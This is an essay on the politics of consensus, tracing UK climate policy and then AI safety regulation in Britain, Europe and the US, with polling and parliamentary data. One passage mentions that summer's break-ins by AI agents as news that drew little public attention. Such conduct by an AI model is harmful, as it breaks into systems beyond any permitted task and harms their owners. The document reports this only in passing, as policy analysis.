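The agreement weakened during the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition. *The politics of climate change in the UK* describes how criticism from the right made climate change more partisan and reduced Cameron's commitment to tackling it. Carter and Jacobs say the period of radical policy ended in 2012–13, when ministers promoted gas and refused to put a new target for cleaner electricity into law. But in February 2015, three months before a general election, Cameron, Ed Miliband and Nick Clegg signed a promise to work across party lines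 on carbon budgets.

In June 2019 Theresa May, in her last weeks as prime minister, proposed replacing the 80 per cent cut with net zero, meaning that a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits. The Commons agreed on 24 June without a vote, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Adopts Law for Net Zero Fossil Fuel Pollution by 2050* (2019), although the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, had raised concerns about the cost. *Parliament legislates for May's net zero greenhouse gas target* (Forster, 2019) reports that nobody spoke against it in a 90-minute debate.

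MPs who criticised the target mostly said it was too weak. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th June 2019* (2019), the Green MP Caroline Lucas says that 2050 is too late, and Labour's Alex Sobel calls the plan "net zero-lite". The Conservative Stephen Kerr supports the target but warns that a goal without a detailed plan is only a wish.

Two days later the House of Lords defeated the government by 155 votes to 116 on a motion that supported net zero but regretted the lack of detail and scrutiny. UK Parliament's list of votes shows that Labour and Liberal Democrat peers voted for the motion and Conservatives against it. The motion's supporters had a point, since a note to the order, UK Government's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* (2019), states that ministers had not produced a full impact assessment. Supporters of net zero made this complaint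 in 2019, and opponents of net zero took it up later.

### What moved public attention

Ipsos groups pollution, the environment and climate change together when it sorts the answers to its monthly open question. The readings below come from Ipsos (2021), Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021) and Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026). The readings for July and October 2021 are calculated from the monthly changes that Ipsos reported.

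| Date | Share naming the environment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 35% | A month after the Greens won 15% at the European elections |
| July 1990 | 30% | Joint top issue |
| August 2016 | 5% or less | Two months after the EU referendum |
| July 2021 | 16% | Pandemic still the main concern |
| August 2021 | 32% | UN climate panel publishes a major report |
| October 2021 | 24% | Month before the Glasgow summit |
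| November 2021 | 40% | COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow |
| April 2026 | 5% | Conservatives and Reform UK oppose the net zero target |

Ipsos switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in April 2020, so comparisons across that date are less reliable than comparisons between 2021 and 2026.

The low reading in August 2016 fits the claim about party agreement, because the leaders had renewed their agreement the year before. But Europe dominated politics that summer, and could have drawn attention away from the environment whatever the parties said about climate change.

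Public attention then rose while the parties still agreed. Many people credit the rise to the school strikes and the group Extinction Rebellion, whose supporters blocked roads in central London in April 2019. In the net zero debate, the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse said young people had played a vital part in a "fantastic rise in public awareness", and Kerr thanked the broadcaster David Attenborough. But MPs' impressions are weak evidence about voters, and the protests coincided with television documentaries and new scientific warnings, which may also have raised attention.

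The sharpest rises in public attention came with scheduled international events. The share of people naming the environment as an important issue rose by 16 percentage points in August 2021, fell by eight between August and October, and rose by another 16 in November. Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index November 2021* (2021) found that 21 per cent considered it the single most important issue that month. The November summit gave reporters a decision to wait for and opposing governments to quote, even though the British parties were not arguing about the goal.

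In November 2021, about four in ten Conservative supporters and the same share of Labour supporters named the issue, so a surge in attention need not divide voters by party. People aged 55 and over were more likely to name it (47 per cent) than those under 35 (27 per cent), although younger people tend to name fewer issues of any kind.

Campaigners and summits can therefore raise attention without a conflict between parties. The Friends of the Earth campaign is better evidence that a movement can have influence than the 2019 protests are, because it made a specific demand that the parties adopted one after another. The campaign succeeded mainly with politicians, however, and evidence on whether a movement can also keep voters' attention for more than a few months will have to come from other issues.

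### How the agreement ended

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 in September 2023 and relaxed the plan to phase out gas boilers. He kept the 2050 target, but complained that the Commons had debated the last carbon budget for only 17 minutes. Two months earlier his party had narrowly held the seat of Uxbridge and South Ruislip by campaigning against a charge on older vehicles in London. The charge was meant to reduce air pollution, not carbon emissions, but many Conservatives concluded that voters would punish parties for expensive green policies.

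Conservatives were divided over the change. Chris Skidmore, the minister who had taken the net zero order through the Commons, resigned his seat in January 2024 in protest at a bill on new oil and gas licences.

Reform UK promised in its 2024 manifesto to scrap net zero. It won 14 per cent of the vote and five seats, while the Conservatives suffered the worst defeat in their history. Kemi Badenoch, their next leader, said in March 2025 that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible. In October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if the Conservatives won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025), of a climate research institute at the London School of Economics, criticised the announcement in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Theresa May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake".

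*Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (Barber, 2026), an article on a left-wing news site, reports that Badenoch said in July 2026 that she would bar candidates who support net zero policies. If she enforces this, a division within the Conservative Party will become one between parties. Reform still wants to go at least as far. *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws* (Lynch) reports that Robert Jenrick, a former Conservative minister who now speaks for Reform on the economy, listed "the net-zero order" among the laws the party would repeal.

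At the end of summer 2026 the Conservatives planned a Commons motion to abolish both the Act and the Committee, but dropped it the night before. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings attacked the plan but acknowledged that the reason for dropping the motion may have been procedural. She explains that only backbenchers can use that kind of motion, and its proposer, Andrew Bowie, had just joined the shadow cabinet. The Act remains in force.

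### Energy prices or a rival party

No climate disaster turned the Conservatives against the Act, and the extreme weather of these years was a reason to keep it. Temperatures in England passed 40°C for the first time on record in July 2022. In September 2026 Carbon Brief's *UK policy* reported that record heatwaves had led hospitals to cancel more than 1,000 operations.

The rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 is a more plausible cause. The Conservatives themselves point to prices. Claire Coutinho, Sunak's former energy secretary, told the party's 2025 conference that Britain had the highest industrial electricity prices in the world, and called the cost of energy a "stealth tax". Bradley reprints the speech with approval in *The Wages of Climate Hysteria*.

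However, the timing does not fit this explanation well. Badenoch had attacked the target as "unilateral economic disarmament" during the Conservative leadership contest of July 2022, when energy prices were close to their peak. She lost, and both finalists promised to keep the target. The party offered repeal only three years later, when prices had fallen but Reform was leading the national polls. High prices also did not favour one policy over another. Gas usually sets the price of electricity in Britain, so Labour used the same bills to argue for more wind and solar power.

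Competition from Reform therefore explains the timing better than prices do, though the two are hard to separate because Reform also campaigned on energy bills. Losing office also made the change easier, because the Conservatives no longer had to defend a government's record on the policy. The new position may not win votes. Heylings cites polling by the research group More in Common suggesting that moving away from environmental policy contributed to the Conservatives' defeat in 2024, although her own party gained many of the seats they lost.

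The British case shows that agreement between parties can end even if no disaster prompts it. Critics had been active inside the Conservative Party since at least 2012. The new factor was that the leadership faced a rival that could take the party's voters.

### Attention after the parties divided

The share of people naming the environment was 5 per cent in April 2026, the lowest since August 2016. If conflict between parties raises attention, as the second prediction holds, the share should instead have grown after 2023. In July the environment was not among the top eleven issues on the Ipsos list, all of which scored at least 11 per cent. Both polls came before the wildfires of August, so they can't show whether the hot summer changed people's minds.

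The low readings for the environment are evidence against the prediction, though other issues explain some of the fall. The 40 per cent reading came during a summit and would have dropped anyway, and by August 2022 inflation concerned 54 per cent of people. But that figure had fallen to 17 per cent by January 2025, and the environment did not regain its earlier place. Concern about immigration reached 51 per cent in September 2025. Immigration was also the main concern of Reform's supporters, 78 per cent of whom named it in July 2026, so the party that broke the consensus on climate was attracting its voters largely with a different issue.

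Ipsos's categories may hide part of the effect. A voter who comes to believe that net zero raises energy bills will probably answer "prices" or "the economy", neither of which Ipsos would count under the environment. Conflict between the parties could therefore have drawn attention to the cost of climate policy while fewer people thought about climate change itself.

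## AI safety in Britain and in European parliaments

Labour promised at the 2024 election to regulate the most powerful AI models but had introduced no bill to do so by late 2026. In August 2026, only 3 per cent of British adults named AI or technology as an important issue facing the country. These two facts could be connected if party agreement lowers public attention. However, the parties may not have agreed in the sense this explanation requires, and the figure could be 3 per cent for a new and technical subject whatever the parties did.

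### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or problems controlling them. They promised to cooperate on research but did not agree to any limits on the models that could be built.

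Sunak did not want such limits yet. In a speech the week before the summit, he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. At the summit, several leading companies instead agreed to let governments test their models before release.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went a little further, again through voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

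After the Seoul summit, the hosts shifted the focus away from safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, concentrated on access to AI and its use in economic development. The scientific report on AI risks that came out of Bletchley, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, continued to appear, with new editions published before both the French and Indian summits.

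The governments at Bletchley agreed that a danger existed but did not decide what to do about it. Their declaration was easy to sign and later set aside because it contained no commitment that a domestic opponent could accuse a government of breaking.

### An institute without powers

Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Despite its resemblance to the Monetary Policy Committee, the institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a release or order a fix, so companies cooperate voluntarily.

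Ministers also did not give up a decision of their own, as they had with interest rates. The companies decided whether to release their models both before and after the Institute was set up. In Colin Hay's terms, the issue stayed in the private sphere. The term "depoliticisation" does not fit well here, because the Institute moved the issue slightly towards the governmental sphere by giving the state some knowledge of what the companies were doing.

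The February 2025 renaming is a better candidate. Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a concession to the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

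Kyle insisted that the Institute's work would not change, and on AI safety in the narrow sense he was largely right. The Institute continued to focus on misuse and to study how people might lose control of AI systems, adding a fund for outside research on loss of control that July. It dropped the subjects most likely to divide left from right. The word "security" also suggests a hostile outsider, a threat on which parties usually support the government, whereas "safety" raises questions about the companies and those meant to supervise them. The new name may therefore have made the subject less open to party argument, though few voters probably noticed it.

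### What the parties offered in 2024

The parties' programmes for the general election of July 2024 differed on advanced AI, though not by much.

| Party | Position on advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Labour | Binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models |
| Conservatives | Public investment in computing power and in research on safe use; no new law |
| Liberal Democrats | A regulatory framework covering all sectors, with international standards for testing and audit |
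| Greens | A precautionary approach, in step with Europe |
| Reform UK | No policy on AI safety |

Labour made an unusually specific promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Kyle had said in February that a Labour government would require these companies to share their test results. The Conservatives had no such plan, but their government had conceded, also in February, that every country would eventually need to legislate once the risks were better understood. The two parties therefore disagreed mainly about when to act.

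Neither campaigned on the difference, so it was not contested in the election. A voter who wanted stricter control of advanced AI had reason to prefer Labour, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, but would have learned this only by reading the manifestos.

### The missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government promised to seek suitable requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but did not announce a bill. In November Kyle said that a bill would follow within a year, making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding and turning the Institute into an independent body. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they had put it off for at least another year in favour of a broader one. Andy Burnham replaced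 Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. His government's update on AI policy that September listed no bill on the most capable models, which ministers call frontier AI.

By then both main parties supported voluntary testing by the Institute and no new law, though neither had announced a change of position. Labour had not fulfilled its promise, and the Conservatives, who had never made that promise, could not easily criticise Labour for this. The Liberal Democrats and Greens still called for more in their programmes. This is elite consensus only in a loose sense, closer to the "passive consensus" that Carter and Jacobs found on climate policy before 2006 than to the competition that produced the Climate Change Act.

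Dissent came from people in several parties. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, took a private member's bill for a central AI authority through the House of Lords in May 2024. The bill fell when the election was called, and he introduced it again in 2025. In August 2025 about sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises over the release of a new model. By December more than a hundred had backed a call, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The Committee's concern was human rights, a broader subject than AI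 safety.

This division cuts across parties and is so far small. A hundred names is roughly one in fifteen members of the two Houses. In 2006 nearly two thirds of MPs backed Friends of the Earth's climate bill, but a party leader had endorsed that campaign.

British politicians have argued fiercely about other aspects of AI. In the spring of 2025 peers repeatedly defeated the government over the use of copyrighted work to train AI models, with support from Elton John and Paul McCartney. Unlike people worried about loss of control of AI, the copyright campaign had organised groups that faced an immediate loss, and a bill already before Parliament that peers could amend.

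### How many people name AI

Ipsos has a category for "AI / Technology" in its monthly open question on important issues, but the share of people who name it is usually too low to appear in the published charts. The lowest of the twelve issues charted in Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2026* (2026) scored 8 per cent, and the cut-off was 10 per cent in June and 11 per cent in July. The full list in Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026) shows that 2 per cent of people named AI or technology among the important issues, and less than half a per cent put it first. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) the figures were 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

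In August, 26 of the 995 people interviewed mentioned AI or technology, and five of them considered it the most important issue. The standard error of the difference between the two months is about 0.7 percentage points, so the apparent rise could easily be chance.

The interviews took place from 5 to 11 August, during a 37-day heatwave and after the public had begun to learn of that summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain’s biggest issue* (2026), the share naming climate change and the environment rose by five points in a month to 13 per cent, the highest since February 2024. The rise is well outside sampling error, which shows that an open question asked of a thousand people can detect a sudden change in attention if the change is large enough. People could feel the heat, whereas they knew about the break-ins only from the news, if at all. This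 contrast fits the distinction between harm that people experience and harm that they only hear about.

Attention to AI hardly differed between the parties' supporters. In August, 4 per cent of Green and Liberal Democrat supporters named AI or technology, as did 3 per cent of Labour supporters and 2 per cent of Conservative and Reform supporters. Each percentage represents only a handful of people, so there could be a modest gap between left and right, but not one nearly as large as the gap on immigration, which 81 per cent of Reform supporters and 14 per cent of Green supporters named. The clearest difference was by class, with 5 per cent of people in professional and managerial households naming AI or technology and nobody in skilled manual households doing so. But Ipsos compares so many groups that a few will differ by chance.

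Even 3 per cent overstates attention to AI safety. The category includes people thinking of deepfakes, screens in schools or technology in general.

Prices soon dominated the news. *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg about the November Ipsos poll, reports that concern about inflation had risen seven points in a month to 37 per cent, level with concern about immigration. Concern about AI could have risen several points that autumn and still been far from the top of the list.

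As in Europe, the figures are much higher when people choose from a list. Between 7 October and 1 November 2026, Britain's official statistics office, ONS (2026), asked 3,520 people to choose as many important issues facing the country as they liked. Ninety per cent chose the cost of living, 79 per cent the NHS and 56 per cent crime. One in ten chose industrial action, although only three of the 995 people in the August Ipsos poll had named strikes or trade unions. AI would probably score higher on such a list too, but the bulletin covers only some of the options offered and gives no figure for AI.

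### Worry about AI, and worry about AI safety

Public concern about AI is much higher. Respondents to DSIT's 2023 survey of attitudes to data and AI gave one word to describe how they felt about AI, and "scary" and "worry" were among the most common answers. In a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators should have the power to stop serious harm from AI. Seventy-two per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten points more than two years earlier.

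In a January 2025 poll for ControlAI, YouGov asked 2,344 adults more demanding questions. Eighty-seven per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI that is smarter than people. ControlAI wants such laws and chose the questions. It is easy to agree that products should be safe, and YouGov did not ask respondents whether they would accept more expensive services or slower growth in return. The results are still useful evidence that a party could promise strict rules without offending many voters.

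Much of this worry has little to do with AI safety. When ONS (2026) asked people about AI in June, the negative effects they reported included fake news (81 per cent), the use of data without consent (77 per cent) and cybercrime (63 per cent). Of these, only cybercrime is clearly the kind of serious misuse that AI safety covers. A party that wanted to satisfy the public on AI could reasonably start with fraud and false images and leave loss of control until later.

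### An agreed issue or a new one

The four-step claim predicts this combination of high concern, low salience and no contest between the main parties. One would also expect it if the subject were simply new. The British record allows a few comparisons between the two explanations.

Labour and the Conservatives converged between 2024 and 2026, but AI had never been a leading issue with British voters. At most, their agreement could have kept public attention from growing, so the case cannot test the first prediction.

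The Ipsos category allows a second comparison because it includes subjects on which politicians disagreed. The Lords and the Commons were in dispute over copyright for months, and parties in many countries are divided over AI's effects on jobs. If political agreement were the main reason people seldom mention AI, these disputes should have raised the combined figure above 3 per cent. It stayed at 3 per cent, which suggests that the newness of the subject matters more.

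Competition from other issues is harder to judge. People gave Ipsos an average of 2.8 answers in August, so naming immigration did not prevent anyone from also naming AI. Yet AI and technology made up less than 1% of all answers. Most people seem to have had two or three issues other than AI on their minds.

Party agreement may have reduced press coverage indirectly, by contributing to the absence of a bill on frontier AI. In Bennett's figures on Nicaragua, coverage depended largely on whether Congress had an upcoming decision. A bill would have given reporters votes, amendments and rebels to write about. The effect might have been small, though, since even the climate bill of 2008, which had a mass campaign behind it, did little to raise public attention.

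The low figure in Britain is therefore probably explained mostly by the newness of AI, and rather less by party agreement. If one party campaigned on AI safety and attention then rose quickly, the parties' earlier silence would look like a more important cause than it does now.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

No large party in western Europe has yet made AI safety its cause, so the effects of party conflict over it can't be tested directly. The nearest substitute is AI's effect on jobs, on which parties do take different sides. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied this issue in 33 national parliaments, mostly European but also including those of the United States, Japan, India and Brazil. Their results don't measure what politicians think about misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

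The researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched these for AI and automation terms in each country's languages and found 19,411 that might be relevant. An AI model then picked out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work, and recorded whether each speaker presented it as a threat or an opportunity and what response they wanted. The model was not given the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model's judgement of relevance matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

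The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Among these speeches, the proportion that concerned work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. The share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work therefore tripled, but only from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Since the search was deliberately broad, AI safety must have accounted for well under 1.7 per cent.

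The party families differed little in how often they raised the subject but a great deal in what they said about it.

| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches | Fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | The more common view | The less common view | Evenly split between regulation and investment |
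| Social democrats | About as common as opportunity | About as common as threat | Support for adoption and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Support for adoption and investment |

(The percentages are estimates that allow for differences between countries and years, among speeches that took a clear view. A speech could do both, so they can add up to more than 100.)

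Overall, adoption and investment made up 55 per cent of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 22 per cent, and training 21 per cent. Compensation for people who lose their jobs made up only 2 per cent, although political scientists had expected a good deal of it based on earlier research on automation. Demands for regulation most often concerned copyright and the creative industries, much as in the House of Lords.

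Radical right parties talk about AI much as conservatives do, as a matter of national strength and the danger of falling behind. It is surprising that they have not attacked AI, because several studies have found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties interpret a new technology through ideas they already hold, and that rules to protect workers do not fit easily with the radical right's ideas.

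De Vries and Hobolt think challenger parties look for issues that divide the established parties internally, as AI safety does. But the strongest challengers in much of Europe are on the radical right, and they have joined the majority on the related question of work. The main critics are on the radical left, which is small in most parliaments and has never been large in Britain's. The British Greens are the party most likely to take up AI safety, since they want a precautionary approach and their supporters are at least as likely as anyone else's to name it as an issue.

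Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, after allowing for party family, country and year. They more often presented it as an opportunity and less often asked for restrictions. Chueri and Törnberg warn that this is an association and does not show how entering office affects a party. Labour's history is consistent with the association, because the party called for binding rules in opposition and delayed them in government. If entering office regularly makes parties more favourable to AI, parties that take turns in government will tend to govern similarly even if their manifestos differ, and an opposition party's promise to regulate AI will be a poor guide to what it does after winning.

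In the study, parties disagree about AI and work along fairly clear lines, but the subject takes up less than one speech in a hundred. For the four-step claim, this is a case of division with very little attention, which again suggests that agreement is not the main obstacle. The evidence covers only what politicians say in parliament, not what voters are thinking about, and parties that express a difference in a few speeches a month are far from campaigning on it.

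### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union passed the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models. The AI safety provisions in the final text require developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

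The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. An Italian social democrat, Brando Benifei, and a Romanian liberal, Dragoș Tudorache, steered it through. Because 85 per cent of those voting were in favour, the large party groups had little to attack each other over on the Act before the European election three months later.

The serious disagreement had come from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. This put a centrist president, a social democratic chancellor and a prime minister from the nationalist right on the same side. Negotiators settled the matter in December, in a meeting that lasted more than thirty hours. Because the dispute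 was between governments and the Parliament, it did not offer voters a choice between opposing positions.

The Act also delegated much of what remained to experts. Technical committees had to write the standards that set out how companies can comply, and another group drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models. These bodies worked slowly. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the Commission proposed a delay, pointing out that the standards were not ready. The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses that were due to apply from August 2026 will now apply from December 2027, and a further set from August 2028. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

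Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics fits this episode fairly well. Few voters followed the timetable for high-risk systems, and companies got most of the delay they had asked for. The one notable tightening concerned sexual images, which had caused public anger. But the standards were late, and it would have been awkward to enforce rules that had not been fully explained. The delay also had little effect on AI safety, because the duties for the most powerful models had applied since August 2025.

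Agreement between parties produced binding rules in the EU AI Act, while the looser agreement in Britain produced none. Supporters of cross-party agreement on AI safety can cite the AI Act as an example, as they can the Climate Change Act. But the overwhelming majority that voted for the AI Act in 2024 did not protect every part of it from revision within two years.

### Which AI risks reach the news

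The second step of the claim concerns news coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI risks the news covers. It used English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, published by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. An AI model picked out 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarised the harmful effects, and sorted them into the categories of an existing AI risk catalogue.

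Social, economic and environmental harms received the most coverage overall, though Indian and Israeli outlets gave them less space. The study compared outlets by political leaning only in the United States. There, left-leaning outlets emphasised these harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, a category that includes part of AI safety. Both groups used politicised language about the risks they covered.

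There is no equivalent comparison for Britain, but Allaham and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of British news coverage. One found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. The other found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023. Headlines are a crude measure, since a slant may appear only in the article itself. Still, the second finding is consistent with British parties not having taken opposed positions.

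The amount of coverage fits less well with the claim that political agreement keeps a subject out of the news. Allaham and colleagues also cite several studies that found sharp increases in news about AI in recent years, when most officials broadly agreed about it. Nuclear power was also in the news in the 1950s despite agreement among politicians. Such agreement may have more influence on whether reporters treat a technology as a political choice than on how much they cover it.

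The researchers could collect only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls. *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Daily Telegraph* all charge readers, so the study probably underrepresents the newspapers that British politicians read most closely. The sample also ends before the American election of November 2024.

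## AI safety in American politics, 2023 to June 2026

AI has divided American politicians within parties as well as between them. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. But California's Democrats have also fought each other over AI, Trump has fought Republican governors, and the two largest campaign groups on the subject each support candidates from both parties. American politicians have argued about AI safety for years, while British politicians have hardly done so in public, so the United States is a better place to see whether division among politicians raises public attention.

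### What politicians agreed on in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their most capable systems before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about the risks. Eight more companies joined them in September. Congress did not vote on these promises, so no Republican had to support or oppose them.

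That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, held nine private meetings on AI, which he organised with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first. Schumer said afterwards that everyone there had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI.

It is easy to agree that government should have a role in regulating AI. The four senators who organised the Senate's AI forums published their conclusions in May 2024. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for research and left Senate committees to write any rules. Congress passed no law on advanced models.

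Josh Hawley, a conservative Missouri Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, both complained that Schumer had kept the public out of the meetings. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a much stricter approach, in which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models. Both the strongest rules and the gentler approach had supporters in each party.

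Biden's order of 30 October 2023 went further than the promises by requiring companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share their safety test results. The order also dealt with civil rights, privacy and jobs, which made it easier for Republicans to attack it as a left-wing project. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order.

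The parties differed on this, but neither presidential candidate campaigned on it. In their only debate, Kamala Harris spoke of AI as a race America should win.

Trump kept the promise to repeal. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". However, his administration kept the institute Biden had set up to test advanced models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. While in office, both parties have therefore supported voluntary testing, but they have disagreed about whether to require companies to report to the government.

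### California's Democrats and SB 1047

The first serious fight over a law on advanced AI was among Democrats. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they neglected precautions and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

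Most Democrats in the state legislature voted for the bill, but Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, publicly opposed it, and eight other California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Rogelberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version.

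Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September. Rogelberg writes that Newsom feared it would stifle innovation and thought it was too broad. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law by the same legislator, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Republicans had little influence on any of this because Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses of the legislature. Californians could not have shown whether they supported the bill by voting for one party over the other.

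### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill containing a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was in it and would have opposed it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states enforcing such laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the ban, and it was the top priority of large companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

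Opposition to the ban was unusually mixed politically. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general as opponents, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. MeriTalk also reports a letter opposing it from more than 260 state lawmakers. Axios (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, or worried about the broadband money.

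Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first reached a compromise with Cruz that, according to Inside Privacy, cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. She then withdrew, saying the clause could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and one other senator from each party proposed removing it altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote to keep it.

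The result overstates how much senators agreed, much as the vote of 463 to 3 on Britain's Climate Change Act did. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had lost. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Nobody can tell from the count how many of the 99 would have accepted a five-year ban.

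The vote was also only partly about AI safety. Cantwell's examples of good state laws concerned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn's concerned children and musicians. But the ban would also have covered state laws on the most powerful models, and without a federal law to replace them, it would have left decisions about those models to the companies. This would have been depoliticisation in the strict sense, moving decisions from the governmental sphere to the private one. Instead, the attempt politicised the issue by giving senators, governors and campaigners a deadline and something to oppose.

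### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* reports that Greene, Hawley and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, resisted. Congress left the measure out of the bill.

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to list the state laws that conflicted with national policy and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

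Sacks argued that companies faced a "confusing patchwork" and needed one federal standard. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* gives some support to the patchwork claim, since 38 states had adopted about 100 AI laws by that July. It also reports that Republican lawmakers and AI developers praised the order.

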